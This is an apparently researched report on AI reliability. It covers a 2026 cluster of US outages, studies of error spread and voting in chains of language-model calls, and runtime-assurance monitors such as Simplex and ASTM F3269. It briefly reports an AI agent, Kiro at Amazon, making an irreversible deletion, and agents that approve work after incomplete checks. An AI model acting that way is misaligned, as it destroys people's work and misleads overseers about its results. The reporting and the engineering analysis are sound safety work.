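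Senator Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made much of this argument publicly. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outages to many organisations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no proof the problems were connected, according to eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026). None of the three published technical evidence.

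Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a *Washington Sun* report that Wall Street and NSA sources had told Congress about AI-driven patches. The headline overstates the article, which says that people overwhelmed systems with updates meant to protect them from AI-assisted attacks. The article also relies secondhand on unnamed sources.

The organisations' own explanations of the causes offer mixed support. Most of the explanations in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

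| Outage | Stated cause | Fit with the patching theory |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A defect in a fix released over several weeks from July | Poor |
| US air traffic | A device installed during a routine replacement of copper lines | Poor |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Unclear |
| Apple | An unspecified internal update | Possible |
| NSA internal network | Trouble during scheduled routine maintenance | Possible |

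The theory fits worst in the cases with the most detailed public evidence. The work at El Dorado was a planned hardware change. Microsoft has not said whether its July fix closed a security hole, but it released the fix slowly, and the fix ran for months before it failed. Apple and the NSA may have been installing urgent patches, as organisations often do during updates and maintenance, but their brief statements do not say so.

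Some experts inferred a shared cause from the number of outages. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". That depends on how often large outages normally happen, and Marlin gave no rate. If they occur independently at an average of two a week, a year has about a 58% chance of containing at least one week with six or more. At an average of one a week, the chance is only 3%. Journalists also look harder for outages after two huge ones, which can make a cluster seem larger than it is. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, by contrast, thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out.

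Slower patching would have its own risk, even if hurried patches caused some of the outages. Google has warned that attackers use language models to work out which weakness a software update repaired and build an attack on it. An organisation that spends three weeks testing a patch may be exposed to such an attack throughout that time. It can reduce both risks by first installing the patch on a few machines that carry real traffic, and by blocking access to the weak part of the system in the meantime.

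### Records that could settle the cause

Testing the patching theory requires each organisation's change records. These should show what engineers changed before the outage, whether the change closed a security hole, whether an AI tool had found that hole, and which normal tests the engineers skipped to save time. If a bank had released such a patch in two days instead of its usual three weeks, and service returned when engineers removed it, that would be strong evidence for the theory. An outage that merely followed a patch would be much weaker evidence.

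To work out where the flood that led to the ground stop began and why it spread, investigators need the device's settings, the technician's commands and time-stamped message counts from the routers between El Dorado and the control centres. Records of SMART's network traffic from 10 to 13 November would show whether it had added a significant load. Engineers could then reproduce the faulty fibre line in a laboratory and run the device with multicasting on and off. A flood only with multicasting on would support HPE's account, while a flood in both tests would strengthen L3Harris's case for changing the manufacturer's software.

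Microsoft could answer the remaining question about its outage by publishing why it originally made the July fix. Its preliminary report promised a final review within five business days of full recovery. If the fix closed a weakness that an AI tool had found, AI would be part of the outage's history, but the records would still have to show that haste had weakened the tests.

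## Experiments on chains of language-model calls

Researchers can study how errors spread by building a small chain of language-model calls, putting a known error into it and checking what comes out at the end, whereas outage investigators have to work back from the damage to its cause, often with incomplete records. The test tasks are sums, quiz questions, programs and puzzles, which are very different from operating pumps and power lines. But the experiments can measure how quickly errors build up over many steps, and how much a second opinion from another model helps.

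### From one model's reply to the next model's prompt

A language model receives text and returns text, and ordinary software links one call to the next. The software copies a model's reply into a template, adds the next model's task and sends the result as a new prompt. To run a tool, the software extracts details such as a command's name and settings from the reply and passes them on.

Suppose a water utility processes fault reports with three language-model calls. A technician writes that pump 4 is vibrating and pump 5 is on standby. The first model summarizes the note but swaps the pump numbers. The second reads the summary and plans to take pump 5 out of service, and the third turns this plan into a valid command for the scheduling program. The faulty pump keeps running, and its standby is now unavailable. The second and third models responded correctly to their inputs, but they could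 not have caught the swap because they did not receive the technician's note.

A multi-agent system makes several model calls in different roles, and each role is called an agent. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing these systems, includes an error analysis of one called AgentVerse running on a fairly small model. Malformed output caused 57% of its failures on mathematics problems and 53% on a set of general-knowledge questions. AgentVerse was an outlier in the tests, so these shares are not typical. Software can detect a format error and ask the model again, but a format check would have accepted the swapped pump numbers.

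### Success over many steps

If each step in a chain succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

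Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before its success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

A model that is 99% accurate on each step can complete a 69-step task with a 50% success rate. At 99.9% accuracy, it can complete a 693-step task at the same rate. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Two models with nearly equal scores on single questions can perform very differently on a long task.

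The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The last assumption means that error permeability is 1 at every step. If a check after each step repaired half of the errors, accuracy per step would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and a chain of 100 steps would succeed 61% of the time.

Real errors also tend to cluster, which can make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose one job in ten involves an unfamiliar type of pump, and a model gets 10% of the steps wrong on those jobs and none on the others. Its average accuracy is 99%, yet about 90% of its 100-step jobs succeed, because the errors are concentrated in the few jobs that fail. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how a chain will perform.

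### How a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to give each total without writing out any reasoning.

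All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The researchers also scored each addition separately, so that an earlier mistake in the total did not count again, and these scores fell as the runs went on.

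The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

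The researchers call this self-conditioning. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text is most likely to continue, and a page of wrong sums may be likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning makes no difference when a single error ruins the task, because it begins only after the first error. It matters in systems designed to survive occasional mistakes. A water tank may have enough spare capacity to absorb any one bad pumping plan, but if one bad plan in the model's history makes the next more likely, bad plans come in runs and can use up that capacity.

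Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, often called thinking models, did not have this problem. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. An operator who switches reasoning off to save time or money may bring the problem back.

Another remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, worked well because the next addition depends only on the latest total. It would be riskier in a control room, where the right action may depend on a valve that someone closed three hours earlier. Asking models to recheck their totals was less effective. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation. The thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking.

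In 2025, the best model, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. Claude 4 Sonnet was second, with 432 numbers. Newer models have since replaced both. However, a sum has a single correct procedure, and being able to do long sums is only a minimum requirement for longer practical work.

To see whether self-conditioning also occurs in practical work, Sinha and colleagues read records of agents' failures in three more realistic tests. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on general research questions, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, since an agent that never had the information to correct a mistake can also repeat it.

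### How failures in multi-agent systems differ

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Experts read the complete records of 150 runs and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Their agreement on the labels reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

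| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 42% | An agent repeats a step that it has already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores another agent's findings |
| Task verification | 21% | An agent approves work after an incomplete check |

Better checking could prevent more than 21% of failures, because a good final check might also catch the result of a repeated step or an ignored message. The categories will probably remain useful for longer than the percentages, because the researchers ran the systems on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old.

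The experts could not read every run, so for the final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* a language model labelled more than 1,600 of them. Its agreement with people was 0.77, according to *Aegis* (2025). The *Aegis* researchers avoided some of the uncertainty in labelling by deliberately causing the 14 kinds of failure in 9,533 runs, so they knew the right label for each run in advance.

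### How far an error spreads

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded hops between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, false information entered the system's record of the task, one agent sent it to another, and an agent then acted on it. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer, so a timer that detects missing answers would have caught fewer than a quarter of them.

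In 90% of the 29 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One, some evidence contradicted the error, but no agent used it. In 41%, the system detected that something was wrong, often because its coordinating agent detected that the work was repeating without progress. As with the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County, this did not lead to an effective response. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct each other.

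In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors spread by running each question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with an error added. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a debate, a parallel vote and a mesh.

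Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error reached only one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that all the agents shared. A single misinformed agent does limited harm if the others still have the correct facts. Errors from a false report that all the agents read are another common-cause failure, and adding more agents gives much less protection against them.

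The largest model was the most accurate on clean inputs, but the shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds of feedback. A company that tested both arrangements only on clean inputs would have chosen the mesh.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how errors would spread by measuring how each agent responds to them and combining the results along the chain, much as Hiller and colleagues multiplied permeabilities. Their predictions ranked the test conditions well, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.47 for a simpler method. Their average error in predicting the size of the effect was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25. The method could therefore help an engineer choose which chain to repair first, but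 it predicts the amount of damage poorly.

The method also helped to find the faulty agent. When the researchers disabled selected agents' functions, accuracy fell to 17%. Restoring the one agent that the method identified raised accuracy to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

### Voting on every step

If a single answer from a language model is unreliable, a system can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for every step of a very long puzzle. At each step, their system repeats the question until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

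With two possible answers, one right and one wrong, it is easy to calculate how often the wrong one wins. Take *k* = 3 and a series of votes in which the right answer wins: right, wrong, right, right, right. Reversing every vote gives a series in which the wrong answer wins. The original series contains three more right votes than wrong ones, and the reversed series three more wrong than right. The original is therefore (*p*/(1−*p*))³ times as likely as its reverse. The same is true of every such pair, so for any lead *k* the probability of a wrong result is:

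*error = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))ᵏ)*

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the right answer wins with odds of 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. The table shows the results for different leads at this accuracy.

| Lead required | Errors per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 90% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.9% | 3.06 |

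The chain goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success for about three times the price. The required lead also grows slowly with the number of steps. A chain with 99 times as many steps needs a lead only one vote larger, because each extra vote divides the error rate by about 99.

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned one move and the new position, and both became input to the next call.

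The system also discarded any reply in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). Very long replies tended to come from a model stuck in circular reasoning. About 10% of these long replies were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. At that lower rate, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

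Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle at almost no cost. They chose the puzzle because the right answer is known at every step and a single wrong move ruins the result. Their success shows that a long chain of unreliable calls can be extremely reliable if the errors are mostly independent.

### When the votes are wrong together

Suppose instead that on 0.1% of steps, something in the question makes every vote go to the same wrong answer. Requiring a larger lead on those steps only adds more wrong votes. The success rate per step therefore cannot exceed 99.9%, and all 1,000 steps in a chain succeed at most 37% of the time.

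Voting can reduce accuracy on a difficult step because it favors whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model gets one kind of step right only 40% of the time, and its wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes reduces success on that step to 23%. A model with an average accuracy of 99% may still have such steps.

Before their main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running the model twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps. The model got no step wrong both times, but a test of that size cannot rule out a shared error on up to about 3 steps in 10,000. At that rate, a chain of 1,000 steps would fail about one time in four.

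The full run, with a million steps, was a much larger test. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The researchers found considerably more such cases when they accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding those replies eliminated some of these cases.

One step needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published examples of wrong replies the model had read one list from the wrong end. It therefore moved disk 13 onto a peg with disk 2 on top, which the rules forbid. Some wrong replies put disk 13 at the bottom of the list and others put it at the top, so the system counted them as different answers and split the votes for the wrong move. A program that checked whether each peg's disks were in order of size would have rejected both versions immediately. Where people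 can write such a rule, checking it takes less computation than collecting more votes and avoids the model's mistake.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly with their running totals. The model calls that voted answered without reasoning, and all received the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes. In Meyerson and colleagues' system, each call wrote out its reasoning and received only the current position, which probably made the calls' errors more independent.

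### Whether different models make different mistakes

An obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how different such models are by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032.

In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

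This comparison somewhat overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are usually more plausible than others. Well-educated people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer. But voting does not correct an error that several models share, whatever its cause. The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, so an engineer would also need to know how often that happens.

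The problem of shared errors is older than language models. In the 1980s, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran each one on a million test cases. They reported in 1986 that the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The students had not copied from one another, but many of them found the same cases hard. A backup of a different design could still have helped at NATS, but multiplying the two failure rates could overstate its benefit.

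### Checking one model with another

A system can use a second model to approve the first one's work instead of voting. Suppose an AI planner proposes 10,000 maintenance plans, 200 of them wrong, and the checking model approves 2% of bad plans in general tests. About four bad plans would get through if the two models' errors are independent, but at least 60 would if the checker makes the same mistake as the planner in 60 of the 200 cases.

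Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This overrating was particularly strong for models from the same company. The grading model also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A cheap model that checks a more accurate one may therefore raise many false alarms and still miss the errors they share.

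Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pair of models against known correct answers. A checker's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will catch a particular planner's mistakes, so the utility should test the checker on mistakes the planner has actually made.

Checking can also fail because the next model never examines the evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain in which the later stages gave a confident probability without verifying that the evidence from the earlier stages had any substance. In another case, agents criticized each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. These individual cases do not show how common either problem is, but a designer can reduce the pressure to agree by recording each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

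Shared mistakes are also a problem when researchers use models to measure errors. Yu and colleagues used one language model to score how much an error had changed the agents' messages. They compared its scores with the combined judgement of two other models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, this comparison is weaker evidence than one with human judges would have been.

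### From puzzles to infrastructure

The chance of an error grows with the length of a chain of calls, at a power company as much as in a puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call only the information it needed and discarded malformed replies. Both practices should also carry over, but the team's success rate is much harder to transfer.

For the puzzle, the researchers could calculate the right move in any position and measure the model's accuracy on thousands of steps in advance. A utility might have only 300 past faults for which its engineers agree on the right response. Even if a model got all 300 right, its true error rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a lead of three votes would be enough for a chain of 1,000 steps according to the voting formula, but 300 cases are far too few to show that the errors are independent.

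Moves in the puzzle are also easy to compare, because two answers are either identical or different. If three calls forecast a demand of 6.1, 6.2 and 9 million litres, the software needs a rule to decide whether the first two agree. Some decisions, such as whether to close a road before a storm, may have no single right answer for the votes to converge on. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether their method can handle such steps. They got promising results in early tests that extended it to multiplying large numbers, where the system itself had to break the problem into parts.

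The most important difference is that the puzzle's starting position was always true. A stuck pressure gauge would give every voter the same false reading, and they could all reason correctly from it and still choose the same wrong action. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of error does the most damage. Checking a second gauge helps much more than asking another model about the same reading.

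Infrastructure is more tolerant of some errors. A demand forecast that is 2% too high usually does no harm, and the next forecast replaces it. Other steps are irreversible, like Kiro's deletion at Amazon. An agent might take 50 harmless steps and one dangerous one, so a company could use a single call for each harmless step and extra votes only for the dangerous one. Extra votes also take time. Several calls can run at once, but a protective relay that has to cut off a damaged power line within a fraction of a second cannot wait for even one.

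The number of votes a step needs can serve as a warning. In the puzzle, the system settled nearly every step within the first few votes, so a utility could pass any step still undecided after five votes to an engineer. This would catch cases where the model's answers vary, but not those where every vote is wrong in the same way, because the system would settle these quickly. To find them, the utility could replay old fault reports with one false sensor reading added and count how often all the votes accept it.

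## Simple controllers that can overrule a model

Voting between models can make an answer more reliable, but it can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Engineers who build aircraft, robots and cars often use runtime assurance, in which a capable but untrusted controller runs the system and a monitor switches to a much simpler controller before the first one can cause harm. The untrusted controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller.

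### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) had already worked on keeping industrial computers dependable while their software changed, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*.

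Sha illustrated the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose a company has a fast new sorting program that it cannot verify. It pairs this program with bubble sort, a slow method that is short enough to prove correct. A checker tests whether the new program's list is in order and has nothing missing. If the list fails the check or arrives too late, bubble sort sorts the original list instead. The final list is correct whatever the new program does, and the company knows the longest it will have to wait.

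Physical equipment is harder to protect in this way. A badly sorted list does no harm until somebody uses it, so the checker can run once the output is finished. A bad steering command changes the car's position and speed, and the simple controller has to start from there. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while it can still bring the car back to safety.

### The safe set

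The safe set contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the system out of danger from then on. For a car, the state might be its speed and its distance from an obstacle. A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a wall 30 metres away is already outside the safe set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, because ordinary brakes can't stop it in time.

The monitor predicts the state that the model's command would lead to and lets the command through only if that state is in the safe set. In a form close to that of *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the rule is:

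*u = m if f(x, m) ∈ S; otherwise u = b*

Here *u* is the command that reaches the equipment, *m* is the model's command, *b* is the simple controller's command, *x* is the current state and *S* is the safe set. The function *f* predicts the state one time step later.

If the system starts inside the safe set, this rule keeps it there. At each step, either the model's command leads to another safe state or the simple controller acts, and by definition the simple controller can keep the system safe from any state in the set. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so engineers can retrain or replace the model without repeating it. The monitor's error permeability is zero for dangerous commands as long as its inputs and predictions are right, but wrong commands that are merely wasteful still get through.

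Engineers can work out the safe set in advance as a formula, or the monitor can simulate the simple controller from each predicted state and check whether it avoids danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version of the second method that does not need a verified simple controller. The system keeps the last backup path that its simulation found to be safe, and follows that path if it cannot find a new safe one.

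### A braking example

Suppose a model is driving a shuttle towards a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and a simple controller can overrule it only by braking, at 5 m/s². The brakes take half a second to respond, during which the shuttle travels 7.5 metres. It then needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, for a total of 30 metres.

The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the shuttle travels 1.5 metres between checks. If the monitor switched only at 30 metres, it might measure 30.1 metres at one check and 28.6 at the next, when it would be too late. It therefore switches at 31.5 metres. The switching distance rises quickly with speed.

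| Speed (m/s) | Travelled before the brakes respond (m) | Braking distance (m) | Added for the check (m) | Monitor switches at (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 52 |

With this monitor, the shuttle stops in time even if the model mistakes the obstacle for a shadow. But suppose the model and the monitor share a distance sensor that reads 10 metres too long. The monitor switches when the sensor reads 31.5 metres, which its records would show as the right moment, but the obstacle is only 21.5 metres away. The shuttle travels 7.5 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 14 metres for braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 14), or about 9 m/s.

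The engineers could allow for the error by switching at 41.5 metres, but the shuttle would then brake earlier than necessary whenever the sensor was right. They could also check that the distance falls by about 1.5 metres between readings. That would catch a sensor that jumped by 10 metres, but not one that consistently read 10 metres too long, because the differences between its readings would still be correct. A second sensor of a different type would help more, if the monitor always used the shorter of the two distances. There would be more needless stops, though, because either sensor could cause one by reading too short.

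The safe set also depends on assumptions about the equipment. On a wet road where the shuttle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 45 metres to stop. If the switch happened at 31.5 metres, the shuttle would hit the obstacle at 9 m/s, even with a perfect sensor.

Most of a system's risk can come from errors in inputs that the model and its monitor share. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the monitor and brakes fail to handle one in 10,000 such commands. The shuttle would then have one accident in a million hours. If one dangerous command in 100 comes from a sensor error that also makes the monitor miss the danger, the shuttle would have about one accident in 10,000 hours.

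### Trials in aircraft and vehicles

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the estimate guided the steering. According to Assured Autonomy, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and had support from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

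Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional methods. One calculated it from GPS velocity, another detected the centre line from edges and patterns in images, and the third used the aircraft's measured acceleration. A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence. It usually chose the GPS monitor, and it used the acceleration monitor when the other two were unavailable. A fourth monitor checked whether the network's current images resembled its training data, which helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing.

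The system could order the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stopped on the runway less often. The team used formal specifications to generate the selector and the program that gave these orders, along with proofs that both were correct.

The team tested the system with two versions of the network that they had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and the other was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This shows the mechanism can work against a realistic fault, but Cofer gives no figures for how often it failed or stopped the aircraft needlessly. The vision monitor may also share a weakness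 with the network, since glare could spoil the images for both, though GPS makes this less serious.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is much further along, as the US Air Force already uses it on F-16 fighters. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who flies until a crash into the ground is imminent. An autopilot then takes over, performs a fixed manoeuvre of rolling the aircraft and pulling up, and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses the system as a worked example and notes that engineers have adapted it for light aircraft and drones.

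The system has to switch late because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and taking over at the first sign of danger would make low flying impossible. Routine use on a fighter is stronger evidence than a staged demonstration, but the ground is an unusually easy hazard to guard against. It doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and nearly the same escape works everywhere. A controller for a car on a street needs a much more complicated safe set because pedestrians and other cars move.

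Recent research tries to make such safe sets less restrictive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes path-following mobile robots whose untrusted controller had learned by imitating examples. The robot had several simple controllers instead of one, and the monitor calculated during operation which states each could recover from in the current conditions. This gave the learned controller more room before the monitor intervened. The researchers report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults. The result is encouraging for small robots, but a car in traffic faces many more kinds of fault than a team can inject.

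A vehicle can avoid collisions and still fail to complete its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. If that budget includes battery charge, the monitor might have recalled some of the Waymo cars that ran out of power in the crowds on 4 July 2026.

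The same method could work in a power system. In an invented example, a model charges and discharges a hospital's battery to save money, and the hospital needs 4 megawatt-hours in reserve for a blackout. The battery can discharge at up to 6 megawatts, so it can lose 0.1 megawatt-hours in the minute between the monitor's checks. The monitor should stop the model from discharging the battery once its charge falls to 4.1 megawatt-hours. This safe set is easy to write because it has one measurable quantity and one limit, but a faulty charge meter would give the monitor wrong readings, as the distance sensor did in the shuttle.

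### What ASTM F3269 requires

The fighter example appears in ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017 by ASTM, an international standards organisation. ASTM still lists the 2021 revision as active. The standard is mainly for drones, though it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through aviation's accepted methods of design assurance, such as a neural network or a part originally made for cars.

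The designer must build four components around this function, each verified to the level that a safety assessment requires. An input manager checks that incoming data is within valid ranges and consistent with known models of behaviour. A safety monitor determines which function should be in control, a switch gives control to that function, and one or more recovery functions supply safe commands.

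ASTM distinguishes between the bounds that the system must never cross and the earlier threshold at which the monitor switches to the recovery function. In the braking example, the threshold is at 31.5 metres, and the shuttle crosses the bound if it touches the obstacle at any speed, which means the runtime assurance has failed. If the shuttle stops one metre short, the recovery function has worked.

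The designer must also calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work. If a shuttle's monitor works in all weather but engineers have verified the shuttle's braking only on dry and wet roads, the coverage excludes ice. The system may operate only within its coverage, so somebody or something has to detect ice before the shuttle drives onto it.

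Several other requirements address weaknesses that contributed to the Tempe crash. The switch must always pass on commands from exactly one source, whereas the brake unit in Uber's car had no rule for choosing between two systems. A recovery function must be available when the monitor selects it. ASTM allows a person to be the recovery function, but a driver looking at a phone does not meet that requirement. Designers must also measure all the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, which would have made Uber's one-second delay hard to justify.

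ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms, but leaves that rate and the size of the safety margins up to them. Two systems could therefore follow the standard and still differ greatly in safety and usefulness. A buyer of a product that complies with F3269 still needs to ask for its coverage, safety margins and rate of false alarms.

The approach appeals to manufacturers mainly because they could improve the model after certification with little further approval. Cofer said the goal was to get the FAA to accept this for drones. Staff from the FAA, Boeing and Germany's aerospace centre helped Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write a paper explaining the revision of the standard. The FAA's involvement suggests it is interested, but it would still have to approve each aircraft. ASTM acknowledged in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial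 drones with complex functions.

### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the model as well as limits on its behaviour. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says developers should show how they selected and labelled their data, how the model performs within its declared operating conditions, and how it handles abnormal cases. After deployment, operators should detect data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour. Putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, so the people who oversee the system need workable alerts and ways to override it and recover.

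The amount of evidence required depends on the risk. EASA says that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. This resembles Sha's argument about sorting, in which the checker ensures a correct result even if the new program is unreliable. For AI that carries out operations itself, however, EASA treats assurance, monitoring and human oversight as supporting one another. A manufacturer with a good monitor should therefore still expect to explain how it trained the model.

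In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann combine statistical analysis with runtime monitoring for a neural network that guides a drone along a runway. They extended a statistical analysis tool to help the network meet EASA's objectives.

Most of this is still guidance or a proposal. EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people, from level 0, where AI only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue that adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A neural network that flies a drone without human supervision would fall under these proposed additions.

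EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not answered them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

### Needless switching

A monitor that is too cautious can make a good model useless. A shuttle following a bus at 15 m/s with a two-second gap is 30 metres behind it. A monitor that treats the bus as a stationary obstacle would brake at 31.5 metres, so the shuttle could never follow that closely, even though many drivers would consider the gap safe.

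The engineers can also account for the distance the bus needs to stop. If the bus can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs about 14 metres, and the shuttle's monitor can wait until the gap falls to about 17.5 metres. But this calculation fails if the bus hits a wall and stops almost at once. Engineers can usually make a safe set larger only by assuming more about the world, and the monitor can be wrong if any of those assumptions is false.

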